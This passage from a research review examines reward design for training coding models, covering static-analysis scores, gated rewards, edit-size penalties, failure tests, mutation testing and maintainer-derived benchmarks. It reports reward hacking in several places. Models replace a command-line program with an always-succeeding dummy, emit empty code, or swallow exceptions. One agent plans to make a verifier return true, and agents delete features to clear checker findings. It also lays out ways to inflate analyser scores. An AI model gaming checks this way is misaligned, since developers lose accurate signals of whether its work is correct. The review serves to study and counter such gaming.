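Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found no such spread. They trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b without first teaching them about the hacks. The models learned to cheat thoroughly, once replacing the computer's command-line program with a dummy that always reported success, but they scored about zero on the six misbehaviour tests from the Anthropic study. Immunity to broad misalignment doesn't explain these scores, because both models became broadly misaligned when the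 researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code.

Nobody appears to have shown anything comparable for defensive code. The nearest evidence is the work on insecure code that *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code that nobody had requested also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, but models trained on insecure code with a harmless educational purpose didn't. The apparent reason for writing the code therefore seems to matter, since insecure code alone didn't produce the effect.

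Most unneeded guards look like excessive caution, which is a reason to expect less harm from learning to write them. Made-up data that passes for real results is closer to deception. Researchers could test whether either habit spreads to other behaviour by training one copy of a model on code that hides errors and another on code that reports them, then giving both the same misbehaviour tests.

The label could also matter if developers use it in training. Some researchers suspect that rewarding a model for something its instructions describe as wrong teaches it to disregard good behaviour more widely. To test this, Yudelson and Ivanov kept rewarding hacks but, partway through training, added a stern instruction never to hack. Hacking dropped briefly, then rose again, and results on the misbehaviour tests barely changed. A developer who forbids silent fallbacks but keeps rewarding them may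 likewise get little more than a temporary improvement.

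## Static-analysis scores as rewards

Static analysers check the code itself, so a reward based on them might penalise the redundant guards and useless classes that tests can't detect. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared rewards on two conventional language models and found that static analysis added very little training time compared with simple text checks, while running tests roughly doubled it.

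Static analysers are made for programmers who want good code and have little reason to trick them. But when an analyser's score is used as a reward, training pushes a model towards anything that raises the score, including changes that don't improve the code.

### What the scores measure

The simplest score is a count of warnings. Pylint, an analyser for Python, turns its count into a mark out of 10. Its default formula is

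$$10 - 10 \times \frac{5E + W + R + C}{S}$$

where $E$ is the number of errors, $W$ the number of warnings, $R$ the number of suggestions for restructuring, $C$ the number of breaches of coding conventions and $S$ the number of statements. A program of 20 statements with two warnings gets 9.0.

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decision points in a function plus one. Each `if`, loop or `except` clause is a decision point, so a guard adds 1 whether or not the program needs it.

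Cognitive complexity, which the company SonarSource introduced in 2017, gives extra weight to nested branches because they are harder to follow. These two functions do the same thing:

```python
def shipping(order):
    if order.express:
        if order.weight > 20:
            return 40
        return 15
    return 5

def shipping(order):
    if not order.express:
        return 5
    if order.weight > 20:
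        return 40
    return 15
```

Both versions have a cyclomatic complexity of 3. The nested version has a cognitive complexity of 3, because its outer `if` counts as 1 and its inner `if` as 2. The flat version has a cognitive complexity of 2.

The maintainability index combines several measurements into one number, which a common version scales to run from 0 to 100:

$$\mathrm{MI} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{100}{171}\left(171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,G - 16.2\ln L\right)\right)$$

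$G$ is the cyclomatic complexity, $L$ is the number of lines, and $V$ is the Halstead volume, which is the total number of operators and operands multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. The index largely measures size. For example, code with 60 lines, a complexity of 12 and a volume of 1,000 has an index of 38.6. With the other terms unchanged, removing ten decision points would raise the index by only 1.3 points, while halving the number of lines would raise it by 6.6.

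Kadam's review describes further problems with these metrics. In a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions, complexity metrics added little information once the researchers controlled for size. In another study, the maintainability index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions. Cognitive complexity has somewhat better support. A meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 code snippets found that the metric correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how understandable they thought it was, but the results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly.

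Analysers also differ in what they flag. The security analyser Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of AI-written programs, while CodeQL, another security analyser, flagged 9% to 17% of the same programs. A model trained to satisfy one could therefore still do badly on the other.

### Raising a score without improving the code

An empty program has no warnings and no decision points. Calculating its maintainability index would require the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, so a tool's developers have to choose a value. Kadam cites a case in which practically empty output scored 100%.

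Pylint's score can reward the opposite fault, because it divides by the number of statements. If a model adds 20 useless statements to the program that scored 9.0, without causing new warnings, the score rises to 9.5. Redundant guards would work well as padding. `if order is None: return 0` adds two statements, and Pylint cannot detect that the caller never passes `None`.

A limit on cyclomatic complexity discourages guards but encourages needless indirection. Suppose a function has 11 decision points and therefore a complexity of 12. A model splits it into four functions, one of which calls the other three, with 3, 3, 3 and 2 decision points. Their complexities are 4, 4, 4 and 3, so the highest has fallen from 12 to 4, but the total has risen to 15 because each function adds one. The split may help if each function does a recognisable job. If the model only cut the original where it was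 convenient, the reader has to look in four places to follow one calculation. The erosion score in SlopCodeBench would still fall to zero, since it counts only functions with a complexity above 10.

Adding up the complexity of all the functions would remove this incentive, except with cognitive complexity, where nesting starts again from zero in each function. Three nested `if` statements count as 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, but if a model moves the innermost one into a helper function, the total drops to 4.

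Complexity scores can also favour a silent fallback over a clear error message. Reading a discount with `order.get("discount", 0)` adds no decision points, whereas this explicit check adds one:

```python
if "discount" not in order:
    raise ValueError("order has no discount field")
```

Plain `order["discount"]` also adds none, and it still fails visibly when the key is missing. But a model that has learned to avoid crashes could satisfy both the tests and the metric by using `get`.

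Rules about exception handlers are more promising, but a model's code can satisfy them without reporting the failure. If an analyser forbids handlers that contain only `pass`, the shop's `save_order` function could comply by logging a warning and still swallow the exception. A stricter rule could require every handler to raise an exception, but it would also forbid legitimate fallbacks, such as showing "price unavailable" on a product page. An analyser that checks only one function can't tell a legitimate fallback from a swallowed failure.

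Type checkers come closer to recognising redundant guards. If a function declares that `order` always has the type `Order`, a checker can warn that the code under `if order is None` never runs. A model can remove the warning by deleting the guard, which is what the developer wants. It can also change the declared type to `Order | None`. The useless check then looks necessary, and the next programmer has more reason to believe that orders can be missing.

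Many analysers let programmers switch off a rule with a comment, for cases where the rule is wrong. A developer who uses an analyser's score as a reward has to disable that feature, or the model can learn to write the comment instead of fixing the code.

### Training on tests and an analyser together

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed the empty-program exploit in early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. When they rewarded a model only for avoiding the defects that their analysis could detect, it learned to produce empty code or comments.

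Their method, REAL, therefore combines two scores:

$$R = \alpha\,q + (1-\alpha)\,f$$

The quality score $q$ is 1 if the analysis finds no defect and 0 otherwise, while $f$ is the share of tests the program passes. A program that can't run, for example because of a syntax error or an exception, gets −1 instead.

They trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For database tasks, the analysis looked for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker type database commands into an ordinary input field. For general programming tasks, it used the type checker MyPy. The table gives results for the largest model, measured on 85 database tasks and 519 general ones:

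| Reward | Database: pass all tests | Database: no defect found | General: pass all tests | General: no defect found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 59.0% | 15.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| Quality only | 63.5% | 100% | 56.5% | 94.4% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 66.7% | 92.3% |

The combined reward kept nearly all the improvement in passing tests and greatly reduced the defects. This is good evidence that a model can learn to pass tests and avoid these defects at the same time. But Yao and colleagues measured defects with the same analysis they used for the reward, so we can't tell from the figures whether the model learned to write better code or only code that passes this analysis. On the general tasks, "quality" mostly means correct and complete type declarations, so a program that swallows many exceptions could still pass the analysis.

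As the second row shows, training on tests alone nearly eliminated safe database queries. The same happened with the two smaller models. A safe query keeps the user's input separate from the database command. It is unclear why training favoured the unsafe form, since both forms give the same results on tests with ordinary inputs. A reward for passing tests can therefore make a model drop a precaution that the program needs, whereas programmers complain that models add precautions it doesn't need. On the general tasks, the share of programs without defects barely changed.

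The penalty of −1 gives the model a direct reason to swallow exceptions. Suppose one operation in a program always fails and every test depends on it. The program crashes and scores −1. If the model adds a handler that catches the exception and does nothing, the program runs but still fails every test. If the two scores have equal weight, as Yao and colleagues' overview of the method suggests, and MyPy finds nothing wrong, the program now scores 0.5, a gain of 1.5 points. The paper doesn't count exception handlers, so it is unknown whether the models learned to do this.

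On the general tasks, only 0.2% of programs from the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained only on quality had detectable defects, but the share that passed all tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. The larger models' pass rates fell much less, so a quality-only reward doesn't always lead to useless programs.

Ouyang and colleagues found no such collapse with Pylint. They divided its mark by 10 to get a reward between 0 and 1, and computed it only for programs that weren't empty and had valid syntax. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using each reward separately. This table shows how many of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, each model solved:

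| Model | Before training | Pylint reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8% | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2% | 67.7% | 59.1% |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1% | 73.8% | 68.3% |

The Pylint reward did surprisingly well, given that it ignores whether the answer is right. But one problem is worth 0.6 percentage points and each result comes from a single training run, so most of these differences could be luck. A function that returns nothing has valid syntax and could score highly, so the syntax check alone doesn't explain why the models kept solving problems. Training was fairly short and penalized drifting from the original model, which may have kept the models from learning to write such functions.

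Ouyang and colleagues measured only correctness, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the code became cleaner. When they added the Pylint score to a reward that already included tests, Qwen2.5-Coder did slightly worse on three of the five benchmarks and about the same on the other two.

Ruff, another Python analyser, supplies one part of the reward in Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*. Their total at each token is a weighted sum:

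$$R_t = \lambda_{\mathrm{sync}}R_{\mathrm{sync}}(t) + \lambda_{\mathrm{lint}}R_{\mathrm{lint}}(t) + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}R_{\mathrm{KL}}(t) + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i(t)$$

The reward terms cover syntax, Ruff's findings, drift from the original model, and task-specific checks such as unit tests. Usefully, they assign each finding to the tokens that caused it. If Ruff flags an unnecessary `except` clause, the penalty applies to that clause instead of the whole program.

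Their 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. But they didn't train a version without the Ruff term, so they can't say how much of the gain came from it. They also report no change in Ruff's findings.

An analyser score can fail to affect training. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward of 0.6 times the test score plus 0.4 times the Bandit score. In the pilot evaluation, Bandit flagged no issues in any program, so every program received the same 0.4. If all the attempts in a training group get the same bonus, it disappears when the training program subtracts the group's average.

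### Adding scores or gating on correctness

REAL's reward is a weighted sum, so a good quality score can make up for failed tests. A gate prevents this by counting quality only if the program works. Consider a gated reward that gives 0 if any test fails, 0.5 if all tests pass, and another 0.5 if the analyser also finds nothing. The table compares it with a sum in which the two scores have equal weight:

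| Program | Tests passed | Analyser finds nothing | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0% | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tidy but often wrong | 60% | Yes | 0.8 | 0 |
| Works, with one warning | 100% | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Works, but logs and ignores an exception | 100% | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Works, but needlessly split into four functions | 100% | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Works, with no hidden faults | 100% | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |

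Under the sum, an empty program ties with a working program that has one warning, and a tidy program that fails four tests in ten beats it. Lowering the weight on quality helps, but doesn't solve the problem. A tidy program that fails a share $x$ of the tests scores more than a working program with a warning whenever

$$x < \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Even with $\alpha = 0.1$, the tidy program wins if it fails fewer than one test in nine.

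A gate also removes the incentive to swallow an exception in a program that fails anyway, because the program scores 0 whether it crashes or fails quietly. The incentive remains when swallowing the exception makes the tests pass. A gate also doesn't help with needless helper functions, padding, comments that switch off rules or misleading type declarations, since a working program can contain all of them.

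The gate also depends on the quality of the tests. A program that special-cases the test inputs passes the gate and can then earn a full static-analysis score. Kadam cites a training run at a leading AI company in which an agent planned to make a verification function always return true. Kadam also cites a benchmark designed to detect special-casing of tests, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks.

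Masud and colleagues recommend a correctness filter of this kind wherever running a program takes little compute. One system they surveyed, Posterior-GRPO, scores the quality of a model's reasoning only after its code has passed the tests. The filter's disadvantage, as with any all-or-nothing reward, is that it gives no partial credit on hard tasks.

Agents can discover that deleting code satisfies an analyser even when they aren't being trained. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 proposed changes to open-source software, and gave three Claude models the findings of a commercial checker. The checker normally flags the deletion of a file that the proposed change had added. The models removed a feature in 7, 2 and 0 of 125 runs each with this safeguard on, and in 19, 29 and 17 with it off. An analyser that only checks for violations would have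 counted many of those deletions as repairs.

The checker's findings weren't the only cause of the deletions, since the largest model removed a feature in 44 of 125 runs when it had no findings and had only been asked to review the change. The checker also reduced over-editing, because agents that had it made no code edits when a change contained no defect, while agents working alone usually edited the code anyway. Wynter's company sells the checker. The agents couldn't compile the code or run tests, which would have exposed some of the deletions.

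In the same experiment, nine free general-purpose analysers together detected only 8 of the 31 violations, which shows how little project-specific information such tools have. Recognising a redundant guard often requires the same sort of information.

### Analyser feedback compared with resampling

Developers can also use an analyser without training the model, by showing the model the analyser's warnings and asking for a revision. Kadam's review of 628 studies includes 124 studies of these feedback loops and another 124 of training. The loops reliably reduce the warnings they target. One loop kept a revision only if a score that included the tests didn't get worse. Over ten rounds, the share of programs with Bandit warnings fell from 45% to 13%, while the share that worked rose from 37% to 47%.

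Only 12 of the 124 studies on feedback loops and 15 of the 124 on training measured any aspect of code quality, apart from correctness, that they weren't trying to improve, so most don't show what else changed. In one study that used human reviewers, they rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks.

A feedback loop also uses several model calls, and using those calls to generate several programs and keep the best one might work just as well. Kadam tested this on four models with an equal budget of four calls. The baseline generated four programs, discarded those that failed the visible tests and kept the one with the lowest weighted count of analyser findings, without ever showing the model a warning. The feedback loop showed the model up to three findings per round and kept a revision if the visible tests still passed and the findings decreased.

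An AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated the results from 1 to 5 for readability and maintainability:

| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines: one attempt | Best of four | Feedback loop | Judge's rating: one attempt | Best of four | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
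| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

The loop left about half as many issues as the best of four, yet the judge preferred the best of four on every model. The loop's code got a higher rating than a single attempt on three of the four models, so the feedback probably helped, though it helped less than using the same number of calls to make more attempts.

The issue counts favour the loop because they include reports from the same analysers that supplied its feedback. On cognitive complexity, which those analysers don't compute, the loop was clearly better than the best of four on one model and clearly worse on another. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also gave the loop lower ratings on three of the four models. Human raters scored it 0.14 points lower, within the margin of error. It is therefore safer to conclude that the extra reduction in warnings brought no visible benefit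 than that it made the code worse.

Kadam also trained the two Gemma models with reinforcement learning, using a strict gate that required a program to pass its tests and have no analyser findings. With four calls allowed for each model, the trained models' programs had 6.3 and 6.7 fewer issues per 1,000 lines than the best of four programs from the untrained models. Both judges saw a clear improvement in only one of the two models, and the human raters saw none.

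The gate prevented the collapse into empty programs, but the effect on correctness is less clear. On an extended version of HumanEval, the larger Gemma model's single-attempt success rate fell from 96.1% before training to 88.3% afterwards. The smaller model's rose from 89.2% to 92.9%, which is within the margin of error. Neither model's rate changed clearly on problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. The HumanEval problems were probably in that training data, and the larger model had little room to improve because it already solved 96% of them.

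None of these measurements counts swallowed exceptions or redundant guards separately. Security research shows more clearly what could go wrong, because researchers can check an analyser's results by attacking the program. Kadam compared 29 techniques for making code more secure against a baseline of picking the best of several attempts. Compared with that baseline, 23 techniques produced fewer warnings from a rule-based detector, but only 6 produced more programs that both worked and withstood the security tests.

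An analyser can also miss the removal of code that a program needs. Kadam cites an experiment in which a model repeatedly revised its own programs and a static analyser checked the revisions for security problems. The rate of hidden security degradation rose from 12.5% to 20.8% with the analyser in place, because its rules didn't detect when a revision removed defensive code.

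## Small edits, failure tests and reviewers as rewards

A static analyser examines only the finished code. Developers can also reward a model using information the analyser lacks, by checking how close the model stayed to the code it started from, whether its code behaves properly when a test makes something fail, or whether a reviewer is satisfied.

### A penalty for large edits

Zhu and colleagues, who trained a small Qwen model to repair programs with planted bugs, designed their main reward to discourage over-editing. If $E(M)$ is the excess edit distance of a repair $M$, the reward is

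$$r(M) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - E(M), & \text{if the repair passes the tests} \\ -0.2, & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

A repair that passes and changes no more than the smallest one scores 0.1. In the earlier example, the model fixes a one-token bug in a 100-token function and adds 60 tokens of checks. The excess is 0.37, so the reward is −0.27, which is lower than the reward for failing.

The same is true of any working repair with an excess above 0.3, which takes about 44 added tokens in a function of this size. This could teach a model to fail. Suppose four of a group's sixteen attempts work but have an excess of 0.37, and the other twelve fail. The average reward is −0.2175, so the working attempts have a negative advantage and the failed ones have a positive advantage. But the model trained this way repaired more programs than the one trained on correctness alone, presumably because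 it soon found smaller repairs that also worked.

The table shows the results on kinds of bugs that the model hadn't seen in training:

| Reward | Programs repaired | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |

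Adding a term for cognitive complexity to the reward tripled the excess and left the repairs more complex than they were without it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the metric is too coarse for small repairs. Most one-token fixes don't change it, so it is little help in judging which of two repairs is better. That explains why the term might not help, but not why complexity rose.

The reward based on edit size alone did well because the researchers built the programs by planting small bugs in working code, so a correct repair is nearly always small. In an ordinary project, a model could make a very small edit that fixes nothing.

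Training the model to copy the smallest repairs worked much less well. That model repaired 93.2% of programs with familiar kinds of bugs but only 45.8% of those with new kinds. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, fell from 32.6% to 17.7%, whereas the model trained with the reward scored 33.2%. The model trained with the reward seems to have learned to keep its edits small in general, without losing other skills.

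The preference also carried over to real bugs in another language. Zhu and colleagues tested their models on bugs from Defects4J, a collection from Java projects, using only those whose fix lies within one method. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average repair shrank from 51.9 changed tokens to 35.3, and the excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. The success rate fell slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0%. The 14-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074, and its success rate after training was 14.5%. Because these success rates are low, the averages cover only the easiest bugs.

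*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also builds edit size into the reward for reinforcement learning. Goel and colleagues list it among the methods that reduce over-editing in single functions. Zhu and colleagues compared their own reward with part of AdaPatcher, which trains a model on pairs of repairs to prefer the smaller one. Trained that way, the Qwen model repaired 71.8% of programs with an excess of 0.064, both somewhat worse than with Zhu and colleagues' reward.

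### What a size penalty misses

The penalty deters an unneeded guard more strongly in a short function than in a long one, because excess edit distance is measured relative to the function's length. The check `if order is None: return 0` has seven tokens. In a 100-token function with a one-token bug, adding it lowers the reward by 0.065. If the model passes 49.2% of the time without the guard, as in the earlier worked example, the guard would have to raise the pass rate to about 63% to be worthwhile. In a 1,000-token function, the same guard lowers the reward by only 0.007, and a pass rate of 50.4% is enough. The guard in the worked example raised the rate to 54%, so the penalty would discourage it in the short function but not in the long one.

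A size penalty can also favour hiding an error over reporting it. Changing `order["discount"]` to `order.get("discount", 0)` takes six token edits, while adding an explicit check that raises a `ValueError` with a helpful message takes eleven. The original line needs no edits and still fails visibly when the field is missing, but a model that predicts a missing field will fail a test has an incentive to use the smaller guard.

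Zhu and colleagues remove comments and then compare the bodies of the two functions, so a model might escape the penalty by moving its extra checks into a new helper function.

Incomplete repairs are a more serious problem. Their training programs contain up to ten planted bugs. If a program has ten and the tests detect only nine, a model that fixes only those nine changes fewer tokens than the reference repair, and its reward rises above 0.1. Across the training methods they compared, 8.5% of the passing repairs were smaller than the reference. Some of these may be neat fixes the researchers hadn't thought of, and others may leave a bug in place.

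On the other hand, this reward counts deletions as edits, so unlike analyser scores, it discourages removing existing error handling that the code needs, though it discourages removing existing clutter just as much.

The biggest limitation of this reward is that somebody has to know the smallest repair. Zhu and colleagues know it because they planted the bugs. A new feature has no smallest repair, and even a bug can have several good ones. One person audited 100 passing repairs that changed far more code than the smallest repair. Of those that could be judged, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits, but the rest were valid alternative fixes, which the reward would also have penalised.

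A developer might use the size of a human patch as the standard instead. On SWE-bench Verified, that would mostly penalise the wrong things, because most of the extra material in agents' patches is tests and documentation. The tests are useful. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the agents' code, the agents' new or strengthened tests caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed. On DeepSWE, whose tasks are mostly new features, 58% of the extra edits were code, so a size penalty would be better targeted there. But a human patch for a large feature is only one of many reasonable designs.

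Penalising the expense of the whole attempt avoids the need for a reference. The AI company Cognition trained its coding model SWE-2 this way. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward as

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, $C$ is what the attempt costs to run, and $\lambda_e$ sets the strength of the penalty for each level of reasoning effort. At medium effort, SWE-2 cost 81% less per task than Cognition's previous model and scored higher. The largest savings came from exploring less of the project, with the first real edit after a median of 18 steps instead of 48.

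We can infer little about unneeded code from this, because two lines of checks add almost nothing to the cost of a 50-step attempt. An agent that reads less could even add more guards, because it may not open the file that shows a failure can't happen. Cognition reports that SWE-2 is better at judging which parts of a project matter, which would reduce that risk.

### Tests that require an exception

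Small edits can still hide errors, and the most direct way to discourage that is to make something fail and check what the program does. For the price program, the test could be:

```python
def test_unreadable_price():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        total(["4.50", "3.00", "n/a"])
```

`pytest.raises` makes the test fail unless the code inside the block raises the named exception, so the version of `read_price` that returns 0.0 fails.

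A few such tests may be enough to remove the incentive to add silent fallbacks. In the worked example, 80% of the hidden test suites never leave out the discount field. Suppose the developer takes one in ten of those suites, or 8% of all tasks, and adds a test that omits the field and requires a `KeyError`. The guarded program's pass rate then drops from 54% to 49.2%, the same as the unguarded one's. If more suites include the test, leaving out the guard gives the higher pass rate. The 8% figure depends on the example's made-up probabilities, but the developer doesn't need to cover every possible failure, because the model's input doesn't show which tasks contain the extra test.

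The test has to name the exception it expects, because a function with a misspelled variable name would pass a test that accepted any exception. It also needs to be paired with tests of normal behaviour, or a model could score well by raising errors on anything unusual. The model's function in Lin and colleagues' right-angled triangle example made this kind of mistake when it rejected a valid input.

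A test that requires a specific exception can be unfair, because one good program might raise a `ValueError` for an unreadable price and another might define its own `PriceError`. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark from Cognition, lists tests that check for exact error messages or function names among the common reasons a benchmark rejects correct solutions. In training, such a test would penalize models for failing to guess the required name or wording, so the task description or the surrounding code has to make clear how the program should report the failure.

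### Breaking a dependency on purpose

Many silent fallbacks concern something outside the program, such as a database or a web service. A test can replace it with a version that always fails:

```python
class BrokenConnection:
    def query(self, *args):
        raise ConnectionError("database unavailable")

def test_database_failure():
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
        get_price(BrokenConnection(), "kettle")
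```

The shop's `get_price` function catches this error, logs a warning and returns 0, so it fails the test.

This test is too strict if the exception could reasonably be handled inside `get_price`. A better one breaks the connection, places an order for the kettle and checks that the shop neither confirms the order nor produces a bill for $0. The program can pass by raising an exception, showing an error page or disabling the Buy button. A second test could make only the first query fail, so that a sensible retry succeeds. For Goedecke's wiki, a test could make the Louvain method crash and check that the program tells the user before it shows alphabetical groups.

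A model trained on such tests could learn to report only the failures that the tests provoke:

```python
    except ConnectionError:
        raise
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

With this handler, `get_price` passes the test with the broken connection but still returns 0 when the query uses the wrong table name. Varying the failure from task to task would help. Making the replacement look like a real connection would also help, because a model that can see the replacement's class name might recognise the test.

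Testing with broken dependencies also requires knowing where the program gets its data. That is easy when the project already has a `connection` object, and harder when the model designs the program from scratch. FrontierCode uses a language model to adapt its tests to each solution's function names and structure before running them. The same approach could connect a failing database to many different designs, but the adapting model would sometimes make mistakes, which would give the coding model the wrong reward.

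### Planting bugs in the program

In mutation testing, a tool plants a small bug in a working program, creating a "mutant", and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass, they can't detect that bug.

A developer could use this to find weak test suites before training starts. Suppose the reference solution raises an exception when a price is missing, and the tool replaces the `raise` line with `return 0`. If the tests still pass, a model could get the full reward with a silent fallback, and the developer knows to add a test for a missing price.

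The same technique can expose fallbacks in the model's own code. `get_price` reads the price from `rows[0]`, and a mutant might read it from `rows[1]`, which doesn't exist. Without a handler, this mutant crashes when a test places an order. With the handler, it returns 0, and a test that only checks for the confirmation page still passes. If bugs inside a `try` block repeatedly go unnoticed while bugs elsewhere make the tests fail, the handler is probably hiding errors.

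Mutation testing might also detect redundant guards, which ordinary tests can't. If `order` is never `None`, changing `return 0` to `return 1` under `if order is None` has no effect, so no test that goes through the checkout will fail. Goel and colleagues got results that fit this when they planted 1,962 bugs in agents' patches for 271 tasks. The agents' own tests caught 73.2% of the bugs in code needed for the task but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code.

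These figures don't show that the method would work as a reward. If the score were the share of planted bugs that the agent's tests catch, the agent could write a test that passes `None` straight to `order_total`. This test would catch the planted bug and make the guard look useful. The score would also penalise a needed precaution against a rare failure that nobody had tested. The method would also be slow. Goel and colleagues planted about seven bugs per patch, which at sixteen attempts per task would mean over 110 extra test runs per task.

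While training SWE-2, Cognition repeatedly used earlier versions of the model to harden its verifiers, the programs that decide whether an attempt has succeeded. If an earlier version passed by using a silent fallback, a process like this could turn that fallback into a new test. The effect of failure tests on error handling would be easy to measure. A developer could train two copies of a model, one with failure tests and one without, and try both on new failures.

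### What maintainers reject

Code with a redundant guard or a useless class can still pass every failure test. Human reviewers are the usual safeguard against both, and the best evidence on how their decisions compare with test results comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge or send back.

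Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from a mid-2024 model to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they weren't told which patches people had written. They could accept a patch or request changes, and METR told them to ignore missing tests.

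The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests. Their scores from the maintainers also rose more slowly, but that result depends on which models METR includes.

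For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- the patch didn't fix the problem or had bugs of its own
- it broke other code
- the code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions

The tests had therefore missed functional faults as well as untidy code. The mix of faults varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only fault was poor code and fewer that failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

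The category for poor code is broad, so the study can't show how many patches maintainers rejected because of needless guards or swallowed exceptions. METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their patches after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The models are now more than a year old.

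Maintainers' decisions would be an informative reward, but noisy and slow to collect. The maintainers sent back 32% of the human-written patches that had already been merged, which partly reflects this noise. They couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and two competent people can disagree about style. Together AI's training run used about 4,500 problems, which would require 72,000 reviews at sixteen attempts per problem.

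### Turning maintainers' standards into a score

FrontierCode is meant to record maintainers' judgement once and then apply it automatically. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its first 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed criteria for judging a patch. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that the developers would not merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores a weighted total of the criteria it meets. This rule prevents tidy but broken programs from scoring well, and it also rules out patches with serious design faults because blockers cover design as well as correctness.

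Lu and colleagues describe several ways of checking the criteria. Hidden tests check behaviour, and the project's own tools check formatting and style. Some limits are mechanical, such as how many lines or files a patch may change. Tests the agent wrote must fail on the original code, which rules out tests that would pass whatever the agent did. A language model checks criteria that need judgement, using a separate written question for each.

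One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that every warning in a C++ program should use. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly handled them like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is unsafe.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only for testing.\n";
```

The maintainers' criteria require both lines to go through `LOG_WARNING()`. The two versions print the same text, so testing the output can't distinguish them. But if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the second line of the model's version will still go to the screen. The model's patch therefore fails a blocking criterion and scores zero.

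The people who write each task also try to cheat it. They imitate a lazy or dishonest programmer and look for an incomplete solution that still scores well, then ask Cognition's coding agent, Devin, to find other ways to cheat. They also write a valid solution unlike their own to check that the criteria don't reject it. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of wrongly accepted solutions than on SWE-bench Pro. Agents could still look up the real fix online, so Cognition gives zero to runs that consult sources containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

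Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. The table gives each model's score at its best level of reasoning effort, and how far it fell from the previous version:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
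| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

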